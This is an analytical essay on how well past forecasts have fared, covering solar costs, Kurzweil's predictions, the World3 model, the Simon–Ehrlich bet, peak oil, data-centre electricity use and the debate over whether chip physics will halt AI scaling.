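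Between 2010 and 2020, the cost of building a solar power system fell by about 15% a year. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections for that decade from nine teams whose models help guide climate policy. On average, the teams projected a fall of 2.6% a year, and none projected as much as 6%. Over ten years, a 15% annual fall cuts the cost by about 80%, while a 2.6% annual fall cuts it by about 23%.

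| Annual fall in cost | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77 | 3.9 |
| 6% (more than any team projected) | 54 | 2.7 |
| 10% (long-run trend) | 35 | 1.8 |
| 15% (actual) | 20 | – |

Someone who had simply extended the long-run trend would also have been too pessimistic, but would have stayed within a factor of two.

Many of the modellers used Wright's law, but they added restrictions that weakened it. Their models work out the cheapest mix of energy sources, often assuming that future prices are known perfectly. An unrestricted learning curve makes such a model add solar plants faster than anyone could build them. To avoid this, the teams limited the pace of construction and set "floor costs" below which prices could never fall. Actual solar costs repeatedly fell below those floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for floor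 costs, and they note that the restrictions always erred by making clean energy look too expensive.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, also underestimated how much solar power people would install. Each year, the agency raised its starting point to match the latest figures but left the general trend unchanged, according to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Even its 2022 net-zero scenario had installations peaking at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. The world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024, as Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University point out in pv magazine. They found the agency's projections of total energy demand largely accurate.

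The IEA says it does not make forecasts in its annual World Energy Outlook, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook*. Several of its scenarios assume that governments keep roughly their current policies, so their installation figures will be too low if governments later do more. That is a fair defence of those figures, but it does not explain why projected costs were too high even in the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation.

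More recently, the agency anticipated a slowdown that others missed. In late 2025 it expected solar installations to drop to a little over 500 gigawatts in 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. It now forecasts 547 gigawatts for 2026, down from 634 in 2025. The research firm BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 gigawatts in August 2026 and has since cut that to 556, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026).

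The main cause is a rule change in China, which installed more than 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. Solar and wind producers there must now sell their power on the open market, at far lower prices than before. In several other large markets, the grid can no longer take all the solar power available during sunny hours. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer had expected the world to reach 1,000 gigawatts of new solar a year between 2025 and 2030. The IEA now expects 632 gigawatts in 2030, and BloombergNEF expects 658.

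Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reports that large solar projects became cheaper in 2025 for the fifteenth year in a row. A forecaster who correctly extrapolated the fall in costs could still have been wrong about how many panels people would buy, because demand depends on more than the price of the equipment.

The slowdown in solar's growth also gives a rare chance to test Moore's law against Wright's. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the world had about 2,400 gigawatts of solar at the end of 2025 and that the IEA expects another 3,600 by the end of 2031. Capacity would then double about 1.3 times in six years, whereas it used to double roughly every two years. If each doubling still cuts the cost by 20%, as under Wright's law, solar will cost about 74% of its present price at the end of 2031. If the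 price instead keeps falling by 10% a year, as under Moore's law, it will cost about 53%.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil has built a larger theory on curves like these. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off. But he argues that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, as when integrated circuits replaced separate transistors, so the combined curve keeps rising. Because better tools also help people design the next ones sooner, he expects the rate of growth itself to rise, and he calls this the law of accelerating returns.

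The difference from Moore's law becomes very large over a few decades. If computer performance per dollar doubles every two years, it will be 32 times higher after ten years. If the doubling time then shortens to one year, it will increase another 1,024-fold over the next ten years.

There is some evidence for such acceleration in computing. Farmer and Lafond cite studies which found that computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may hold only for 50 years or less. Kurzweil applies the idea far more widely, to biological evolution, medicine and the economy. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. American life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year, and the predicted increase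 did not happen. His starting figure was more than twice the real one, so his forecast would probably have been too high even if the trend had accelerated.

He also argued that physical resources would not stop the exponential growth. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he wrote that chips use insignificant amounts of electricity and that software uses virtually no resources. That was reasonable for a desktop computer at the time, but developers now plan data centres that need as much power as a city.

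### Kurzweil's scores

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019 and later years, often in detail. When he reviewed his own record, he counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct, or 94%. In another count, he rated 127 of 147 as correct, or 86%. The 127 included 12 that he called "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two off.

In an outside assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the ratings from the nine volunteers who worked with him directly, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group recruited through the website Youtopia was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. In both groups, slightly more than 10% of the ratings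 were "cannot decide".

A follow-up assessed Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which he had made 20 years ahead rather than 10. Karnofsky reports that the assessors rated 52% of the predictions flatly false, and that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one.

Part of the gap between the scores Kurzweil gives his predictions and the scores others give them comes from how people divide the predictions into separate claims. Kurzweil wrote that "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and added that local roads were still mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, so a failed prediction counted as one hit and one miss. Kurzweil's own percentage would rise if he split only the predictions that came true into separate claims.

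Vague words account for more of the difference. Kurzweil often wrote that something would be "common" or "ubiquitous". A generous scorer can accept a product that is on sale somewhere, while a strict one expects to see it in most homes. Readers of Armstrong's results also suggested that volunteers might not have heard of the newest products, which would make them too harsh, or that Kurzweil might overestimate how widely people used them. Nobody has tested which of these mattered more. But the two groups of volunteers had no stake in the result, and the shares of predictions they rated true differed by 12 percentage points, so some of the disagreement has nothing to do with Kurzweil's self-interest.

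Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30% accuracy was far better than chance, because the predictions were so specific. That is plausible for a claim such as personal computers with no moving parts, but Armstrong had no baseline, and several readers asked how he knew. His criticism of Kurzweil's self-assessment is better supported, because no outside group's figure came near the 86% Kurzweil gave himself.

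Kurzweil mostly expects things too soon, and the drop between his 2009 and 2019 scores suggests that adding a few years to his dates may not be enough. If he forecasts acceleration and a technology grows only steadily, the gap between forecast and reality widens every year, so a correction that works for a forecast ten years ahead will be too small for one twenty years ahead.

### Kahn and Wiener, and the case for futurists

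Kurzweil's 2009 score is close to that of an earlier and more cautious-looking project. In 1967, Herman Kahn, who later worked with Julian Simon against the pessimists, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute and listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each forecast independently, and they judged about 45% of the list accurate (Muehlhauser, 2017).

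The four highest-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communications, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts directly to homes, and lasers with many uses. Of the four lowest-rated, two were about human hibernation, one was about cheap missile defence, and one was about using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser rejects the more charitable reading, that they meant only a fair chance for each innovation, because of a second list in the same book. They said they would accept roughly even bets, "give or take a factor of five", on the 25 "less likely" innovations on that list. That implies probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have thought the 100 innovations on the main list were even more likely. At 83% for each of those 100, their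 Brier score would be about 0.39, worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

Karnofsky judges this record less harshly. He thinks people tend to get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right but present them with far too much confidence. He considers overconfidence a separate fault that doesn't make the predictions worthless. He commissioned a study of predictions by three science-fiction writers. Arthur C. Clarke, the most prolific of the three, was right on 129 of the 277 predictions that the scorers could settle, or 47%, close to Isaac Asimov's 44%.

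Karnofsky argues that today's AI forecasts should do better. The three writers mostly gave offhand opinions, while AI forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and practised assigning probabilities. He thinks the AI forecasts would be worth taking seriously even if they were only as good as Asimov's.

He is right that a 50% chance of something enormous deserves attention. The claim about effort is weaker, because Kahn and Wiener had a research institute and five years of work behind them, and their hit rate was about the same as that of Asimov and Clarke, who were writing essays and giving interviews. The comparison is rough, since the lists may have differed in difficulty, but it gives no sign that more research produces more hits. Practice with probabilities is a better reason for hope, since overconfidence was the clearest fault in the older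 forecasts.

### What technology can do and what people do with it

The study of science-fiction writers also shows which kinds of prediction tend to fail. Its scorers separated claims about what technology would be able to do from claims about how it would affect the economy or culture. The percentages below exclude ambiguous predictions and near misses.

| Writer | Correct on what technology could do | Correct on its economic and cultural effects |
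|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers predicted capabilities better than effects, although the numbers for Asimov and Robert Heinlein are small. Forecasts of effects can fail at more steps, because the machine has to work and then people have to want it, pay for it and change how they live.

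The evidence that information technology is easier to predict than physical technology is weaker and comes mostly from examples. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. But he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people do business from Tahiti as easily as from London. But he also imagined fusion-powered factories extracting metals from seawater, perhaps before 2000, and in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars within a few decades. Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts were also mostly about information technology, and their worst were mostly about physical technology.

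One reader who went through Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 found a similar pattern. The reader thought Kurzweil had generally expected too much change in hardware and biology. Computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, for example, were still far off. His software predictions did better. Speech recognition, live captions on glasses and translation apps for ordinary conversation had all arrived, some only in the last few years before 2019.

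The reader added that nobody extending the trends in translation and speech software in 1999 would have expected those successes. The methods of the time were improving too slowly, and the programs that finally worked used neural networks, which Kurzweil had also expected to be in wide use. His faith that new methods would replace old ones led to better forecasts there than extending the trends would have, but it also led to one of his worst forecasts, on life expectancy.

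## How well have forecasts of resource limits done?

Forecasters of resource limits estimate when something will run short, such as copper ore, oil or the output of power stations, whereas forecasters who extend cost curves estimate how quickly something is getting cheaper. Most dated forecasts of shortage came too early, and one of the best known was wrong by more than a factor of ten. A few stayed correct long enough to matter over a decade.

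### How World3 works

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) used a computer model called World3. The model covers the years 1900 to 2100 and has five main parts: population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution.

The model keeps account of stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as people, factories or ore in the ground. Flows, such as births, deaths and investment, add to a stock or drain it. At each step the computer updates every stock:

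new stock = old stock + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

*Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) translated the whole program by hand to see how it worked. Of its roughly 150 equations, only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. The others link the parts, for example by calculating how health spending affects life expectancy. They depend on more than 400 constants and table entries, which the modellers had to estimate.

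Growth comes from two feedback loops. More people have more children, and more factories produce more machinery for building factories. Other loops slow this growth. The stock of non-renewable resources can only fall, and as it falls, each tonne takes more machinery to extract, which leaves less to invest elsewhere. Eventually investment no longer replaces the factories that wear out, so industrial output falls, and farms and hospitals lose the supplies they depend on.

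Delays turn this slowdown into an overshoot. Suppose pollution grows by 4% a year and takes 20 years to do visible harm. By the time people notice that they have passed the safe level, pollution is 2.2 times that level. If it grew by 0.5% a year, it would be only 10% above the safe level after the same delay.

In the "standard run", which assumes no great change in how the world works, resources run low first. The modellers then tried one remedy after another:

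- With twice the resources, industry grows for longer and pollution ends the growth.
- Recycling that cuts the need for new material to a quarter makes no difference to that outcome.
- Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter as well lets growth continue until farmland runs short.
- Doubling crop yields on top of that brings the pollution crisis back, because industry soon produces four times as much.
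- Adding perfect birth control leads to three crises at once.

Only when people also chose to stop the growth of population and industry did the model settle down.

*The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the modellers designed their scenarios so that every path that assumes growth, capitalist or socialist, ends in collapse. The mathematics supports this, because a model that combines exponential growth, fixed ceilings and long delays will overshoot with almost any inputs. The collapse therefore follows from the assumptions, and the real dispute is whether the ceilings are fixed.

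Like Julian Simon, economists such as Robert Solow said that prices and substitutes would lift resource limits. The World3 team had modelled both, along with better mining, for single metals. In their chromium example, supplies lasted 125 years, compared with 95 if use kept growing, and doubling the deposits added only another 20. But World3 treats coal, iron and every other mineral as one generic substance, so any mineral can replace any other, while nothing from outside the stock, such as sunlight, can replace them.

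### Scenarios and the forecasts inside them

The book offers scenarios. Meadows and colleagues wrote that their graphs "are not exact predictions" and deliberately omitted the vertical scales. They compared their aim to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will come down, without knowing when or where. They also considered each curve meaningful only up to the point where growth ends, because people in a collapsing society would change their behaviour in ways the model did not include.

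*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made one conditional forecast. Without a major change in the system, growth in population and industry would certainly stop within a century, which means by 2072. Nobody can score that forecast yet, and the book doesn't define "major change".

A popular story says that the book predicted collapse, or the end of key resources, before 2000. Turner (2008) and later defenders reject this, and they are right about the graphs, in which the turning points all come after 2000. The story probably owes something to a table of mineral reserves, which gives the years that each would last if its use kept growing at rate r:

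years left = ln(r × s + 1) ÷ r

Known copper reserves were enough for 36 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grew by 4.6% a year, they would last 21 years, and reserves five times as large would last 48. The corresponding figures for gold were 11, 9 and 29 years. The team said that actual supplies would depend on much more than this calculation, including prices and new mining technology.

The copper figure went wrong because a reserve is only the metal that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so it grows when they explore or when prices rise. Since 1970 the world has mined more than twice the copper in that table, and the US Geological Survey now puts the remaining reserves at nearly a billion tonnes, about three times the 1970 figure.

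### Fifty years of data

Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run matched them well. He reached the same conclusion in his 2012 and 2014 updates. This was a real test because the modellers could not have seen any of those data.

In 2021, Herrington repeated the exercise in *Update to limits to growth*, using the 2004 version of World3 and data up to about 2019. She compared ten variables, including food, industrial output and services per person, with four scenarios.

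| Scenario | Assumption | How it ends | Times it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAU (business as usual) | Past patterns continue | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| BAU2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| CT (comprehensive technology) | BAU2 plus very fast technical progress | Moderate decline, as technology becomes costly | 7 |
| SW (stabilised world) | CT plus a deliberate end to growth | Steady population and welfare | 3 |

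Her first measure of fit has two parts, and both look only at the end of the record:

value error = (model − data) ÷ data

rate error = (change in model − change in data) ÷ change in data, over the last five years

Her second measure covers the years since 1990:

normalised error = √(average of (model − data)²) ÷ average of the data

She counted a scenario as a possible best fit if its value and normalised errors were within 20% and its rate error was within 50%. Rate errors often exceeded their limit, while value errors mostly stayed within theirs, and she says the rate errors usually determined which scenario came closest.

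Two years later, *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues) adjusted the model to fit the data instead. Their program varied 35 of World3's settings, one at a time, and kept the changes that brought the model's curves closer to data from the last 50 years. This cut the total error by 18% compared with BAU. In the recalibrated model, a lack of resources still causes collapse between 2024 and 2030. Most variables peak higher and later than in BAU, with food peaking a few years later and pollution about 50 years later. Industrial output also peaks higher, but earlier.

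### Does a good fit say anything about collapse?

The scenarios in these studies stay close together until about 2020, so a good match before then shows that World3 reproduces growth but is little evidence of what happens when growth ends. Herrington says that a few more years of data could change her ranking. Her best-fit counts add up to 20 for ten variables because scenarios often tied. CT ranked first even though it assumes that pollution emissions fell by 10% between 2000 and 2020, a period when carbon dioxide emissions rose.

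The rankings are also fragile. The rate error for deaths under BAU is 109% in Herrington's master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (published under her earlier name as Branderhorst, 2020), but 12% in her article. For industrial output, Herrington found BAU2 closer to the data, while Nebel and colleagues found BAU closer by a wide margin.

Where the curves have separated, some of the evidence goes against the model. A rate error below −100% means the modelled and real values moved in opposite directions. For food per person the error was between −193% and −342%, so food per person was already falling in all four scenarios while it was still rising in reality. In BAU, human welfare was also falling while real welfare was rising, and industrial output per person had almost stopped growing.

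None of these studies compared World3 with a simple baseline such as "the recent trend continues". That baseline would probably have matched most of the curves about as well until 2020.

Another problem with the recalibration is that a program with 35 settings to adjust can improve the fit by choosing values that make no sense. The new share of working-age people in the labour force is 1.02, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116. The fit for food and human welfare got worse. The team found that the best estimate of the world's resources depended on where the search began, and they warn readers not to rely on the timing of the peak.

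Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, reran the recalibrated model and confirmed that it projects a collapse in industrial output by 2025. That collapse did not happen. Warm attributes the error to data distorted by the pandemic, and he raised the assumed stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes so that the model's output would follow world motor vehicle production. In his version, industrial output peaks at about the present and population starts to decline around 2030.

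This is a blog post that fits one setting to one product, and Warm says that vehicle production up to 2028 could still match any of three different resource estimates. It also shows how the forecast can avoid being disproved, because the predicted date of collapse can always move later if each year without a collapse leads to a larger resource estimate. A sceptic should ask World3's users to commit to one resource estimate now and say what level of industrial output in 2030 would prove them wrong.

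### Five metals, ten years

Simon did get an opponent to agree on a test in advance. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. The loser would pay the difference between the original $1,000 and the metals' 1990 price, adjusted for inflation. In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the inflation-adjusted price had fallen by about 58%.

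Simon's theory explains part of the fall in prices. Telephone companies, for instance, were replacing copper wire with glass fibre. But tin fell largely for a reason unrelated to ingenuity, the 1985 collapse of an international cartel that had kept the price high.

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) recalculated the bet's outcome for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%, and 59.5% of the 25-year periods. The decade he bet on was among his 15 worst, and the one ending in 2008 was his best.

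Those percentages are less firm than they sound because the ten-year periods overlap. The period from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with the one from 1951 to 1961, so the 99 results cover only about ten separate decades. In an earlier count using separate decades, Simon won five out of ten. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* cites Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, who also found that the winner changes from decade to decade.

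Simon's supporters get a much better result by measuring prices in hours of work. By that standard, the five metals have become 1.75% more abundant each year since 1900, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Luck or insight?*, so the hours needed to buy them have halved about every 40 years. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* puts the total increase in abundance at 546% between 1900 and 2022.

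Both sides can be right, because they measure different things. If, after inflation, copper costs the same and wages double, a worker needs half as many hours to buy it. People can afford more copper, even though mining has not improved relative to the rest of the economy. The hours-of-work figures therefore depend heavily on wages. They support Simon's claim that people become better off, but are weaker evidence that metals are getting easier to supply.

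We can learn even less about World3 from the bet. As Branderhorst points out, none of the model's makers took part, and World3 does not represent individual metals or their prices.

The two sides never agreed on a second bet. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed 15 indicators, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and tropical forest area. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare directly. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won on most of the well-measured indicators over the first ten years, though their advantage shrinks over a longer period. *Truth Serum* reports that Simon would have won on the measures he preferred.

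### Peak oil

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast that American oil production would rise and fall along a bell-shaped curve, peaking when companies had extracted half of all the oil they ever would. He estimated that the peak would come around 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. Production peaked in 1970 and by 2008 had fallen to about half that level.

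Later forecasters estimated the total from the production record itself. If production follows Hubbert's curve, then:

annual production ÷ production to date = a × (1 − production to date ÷ total)

This is a straight line when plotted against production to date, and it reaches zero at the total. The constant a sets how fast production grows at first. The estimate of the total depends on how the forecaster groups the data. Warm got 2.05 trillion tonnes when he applied the method to all the world's fossil fuels together, but 1.8 trillion when he applied it separately to China and the rest of the world and added the results.

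More detailed models can be just as sensitive to their settings. *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy* (2025) changed each of the three settings in its oil model by 10%, one at a time. For two of the three, the change moved one of the model's main quantities in 2100 by more than 40%.

Hubbert's forecast for the world was much less accurate than his forecast for the United States. He expected world production to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. In 2000, production was about twice that and still rising. In 1998 Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, two oil industry veterans, forecast that production of conventional oil, the kind that flows easily from ordinary wells, would begin to decline before 2010.

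That narrower forecast was nearly right. The International Energy Agency has placed the peak of conventional crude at 2006 and, in a later report, at 2008. Oil briefly passed $140 a barrel in 2008. High prices made it worthwhile to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and cracking the rock with pressurized water, and by 2018 the United States was producing more oil than it had in 1970.

So the warning was right about conventional oil but not about oil as a whole. Hubbert's curve was a good guide to US oil production for nearly 40 years, far longer than the period these forecasts of AI and energy cover. The eventual recovery fits Simon's theory, which allows for a period of adjustment, but the adjustment took 48 years.

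The next peak in oil production may not be evidence of scarcity. Warm finds two almost equal highs in world crude production, in November 2018 and August 2025, and thinks that geology is about to force a decline. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, forecast in 2012 that fossil fuel use would peak around 2030 because renewable energy was replacing it. The same peak could fit both forecasts, so anyone scoring them would have to look at prices, because scarcity should push the price of oil up and falling demand should push it down.

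### Half of America's electricity

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated in a Forbes article, "Dig More Coal – the PCs Are Coming", that the internet already used 8% of American electricity. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half within a decade. Investors and politicians repeated the figures.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked Mills's estimate against measurements. Mills had assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, while a typical computer and screen drew around 150. After making similar corrections to other figures, Koomey's team found the total was about eight times too high, so the internet used roughly 1% of the country's electricity.

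The growth forecast also failed. In 2010, a year after the deadline, data centres used about 2% of American electricity. People had bought far more computers, as Huber and Mills expected, but flat screens replaced glass tubes, laptops replaced desktops and chips did more work per unit of energy.

Eric Masanet, Koomey and three colleagues measured the same effect worldwide in *Science* in 2020. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing in data centres rose about 6.5-fold, while their electricity use rose by only 6%, to 205 terawatt-hours, or about 1% of the world's electricity use. Servers became more efficient, operators ran more programs on each one, and companies moved work from small server rooms to very large data centres, which waste much less power on cooling.

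The arithmetic shows how close that balance was. Computing grew by about 26% a year and the energy needed for each unit of it fell by about 20%:

1.26 × 0.80 = 1.01

Electricity use therefore rose by about 1% a year. If computing had grown by 60% a year with the same gains in efficiency, electricity use would have risen by 28% a year and doubled in less than three years.

Something like this has since happened. Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory, again including Koomey and Masanet, estimated that American data centres used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and 176 in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity that year. The growth came largely from servers built for AI. The International Energy Agency put the world total for 2024 at 415 terawatt-hours, about twice Masanet's figure for 2018, and demand is still rising fast. Some of the earlier savings, such as those from closing wasteful server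 rooms, were also hard to repeat.

Huber and Mills were still wrong, since fourteen years after their deadline the share was less than a tenth of what they had projected. But anyone who had expected the flat trend from 2010 to 2018 to continue would also have been wrong, because within five years their forecast would have been too low.

### The common error, and where the warnings held

The failed forecasts all extended the growth in demand but mistakenly held fixed something that people could change. This was the size of the reserves in the copper table, the power that a computer needs in Huber and Mills's forecast, and the kind of rock worth drilling in the world peak-oil forecasts. The forecasts failed once shortages or high bills gave people a reason to change these things.

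The warnings proved more justified where people didn't have to pay for the scarcity. Meadows and colleagues reported in 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air was increasing by about 0.2% a year, and hoped that nuclear power would stop the rise before it had any measurable effect on the climate. At that rate, the concentration would have risen from about 325 parts per million in 1970 to 363 in 2025, but it reached about 427. Copper buyers pay higher prices when copper is scarce, but most people who burn coal or oil pay little or nothing for the damage.

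Even here World3 itself was a poor guide. Its general index of pollution ran more than 60% ahead of carbon dioxide in Herrington's comparison.

Warnings were also right for a time where a substitute existed but took years to develop, as with American oil. In a ten-year forecast, how quickly people can replace a scarce input matters more than how much of it is left. The poor record of forecasts that the world would run out of materials is therefore evidence against the resource-limits claim, but much weaker evidence against the delay claim.

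## Will the physics of computing stop AI progress?

Most past forecasts of scarcity failed because people found substitutes or learned to use less. Tim Dettmers argues that chips are different because engineers have already made nearly all the substitutions physics allows. If he is right, developers who want more computing power will have to buy more chips about as good as today's.

### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

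A chip does arithmetic in tiny circuits and stores most of its numbers elsewhere, so it has to fetch two numbers before it can multiply them. According to Dettmers, the resources needed for fetching rise with the square of the distance, while those needed for the arithmetic hardly change. He gives the example of the cache, a small store of data near the processor. Chips have three levels of cache built with the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals travel further.

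Smaller transistors made arithmetic much more efficient but helped far less with moving data. Designers responded by giving memory more of each chip, and it now fills almost all of the space. Dettmers says an engineer could easily fit 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations a second) on one chip, but memory couldn't supply data fast enough to use it.

The same problem arises when a chatbot answers a single person. For each word, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and does about two operations with each one. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, but it can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. An 8-bit number takes up one byte, so to stay busy the chip must do this many operations for each number it reads:

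1,979 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 590

When a chip serves one user, it does only two operations for each parameter it reads, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators get around this by serving hundreds of users each time the chip reads the parameters. Dettmers therefore thinks that large models are cheap to run only for companies with many users.

### Linear progress needs exponential resources

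Dettmers then argues that each improvement takes more resources than the last. If every step up in a model's ability takes ten times as much computing, three steps take 1,000 times as much. He sees the same pattern in physics, where experiments that cost billions have mostly ruled theories out. He thinks the pattern applies to ideas too, because most new ideas refine old ones. In his view, the transformer, the neural-network design behind most leading language models, is already close to the best that physics allows.

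For years, better chips offset this problem. If a step needs ten times as much computing but computing costs a tenth as much, the step costs the same as the last one. Dettmers says this ended around 2018, when GPUs stopped giving more performance for the money. Since then, manufacturers have added features that can each help only once, such as circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory and shorter numbers. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the arithmetic a chip can do. Manufacturers have gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. Two more halvings would leave only one bit, and Dettmers thinks even those would bring no real gain, because saving memory would now reduce speed and gaining speed would take more memory.

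He expected that improvements in how companies connect chips would run out in 2026 or 2027, so he gave scaling one or perhaps two more years. He also rejects the idea of a runaway superintelligence. It would face the same rising costs, so he expects it to fill gaps in what AI can do without moving the frontier much.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that scaling will end if chips stop improving. Computing resources can grow exponentially without better chips as long as someone keeps paying for more chips, which has happened so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more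 than the city of San Diego uses on average.

The one-year version of Dettmers's forecast looks wrong, because the year is nearly over and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI progress has sped up. The longer version runs until December 2027. His claim about the chips themselves is still open, because capacity could have doubled through developers buying more of the same hardware. Testing it would require comparing the price of a fixed amount of arithmetic, at a fixed number of bits, across several generations of chips.

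### Fu's reply

Dan Fu leads research on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, at the cloud company Together AI. He answered Dettmers within a week or so, and Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. He first argues that developers waste most of their computing capacity. Leading training runs often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and chips answering users often reach less than 10%.

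Meta's figures support the first number. Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, quotes Meta as saying it got 390 trillion operations a second from each of 32,000 GPUs while training Llama 4 Behemoth. That is 20% of an H100's peak.

Raising this to 40% would double the useful computing without new chips, but at the recent pace of construction, developers get the same doubling from new buildings every seven months. Even perfect use of the chips would add only as much as about 16 months of building, and developers can make this gain only once, too. The very low figure for answering users also partly supports Dettmers, because the chips spend much of that idle time waiting for data.

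Fu's remedy is to design software and hardware together. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, also expects more from this approach than from faster chips.

Fu's second point is that models lag behind hardware, because developers have to install chips, train a model on them and test it before outsiders can judge the result. By January 2026 Nvidia's newer B300 was bringing in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini model might mark a plateau, but the models of 2025 could show little of what the newer chips would do. The progress of 2026 fits Fu's view, though the new hardware may not have caused it, because METR guessed that most of the speed-up came from AI's own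 work.

Dettmers and Fu agree about more than the titles of their pieces suggest. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both urged people to use AI agents, and Fu said agents could already help write GPU kernels, which he considers some of the hardest programming. Dettmers's research also shows how much developers can gain without better chips. His team's basic recipe for training a coding agent beat the previous best open-source method and cost $500 to run.

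### The brain as a yardstick

Dettmers had made a hardware argument ten years earlier, in a 2015 blog post estimating that the human brain does at least 1.075 × 10²¹ operations a second. He treated each neuron as a small neural network because the branches that carry signals into a neuron also process them. He called the figure a minimum because it left out processing by proteins and genes.

He then compared the brain with the fastest supercomputer of the time, using HPCG, a test that depends on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. The machine reached 0.58 petaflops (0.58 × 10¹⁵ operations a second). Closing the gap would take 21 doublings.

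| Time per doubling | Supercomputer matches the brain |
|---|---|
| About 1 year | 2037 |
| 1.8 years | 2053 |
| 3 years | 2078 |

Dettmers favoured the slowest rate and thought even a date after 2100 might be roughly right. He concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely.

By his own measure, he forecast hardware fairly well. The best score in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) is 22 petaflops, 38 times the 2015 figure, so the top score has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach 10²¹ flops around 2059.

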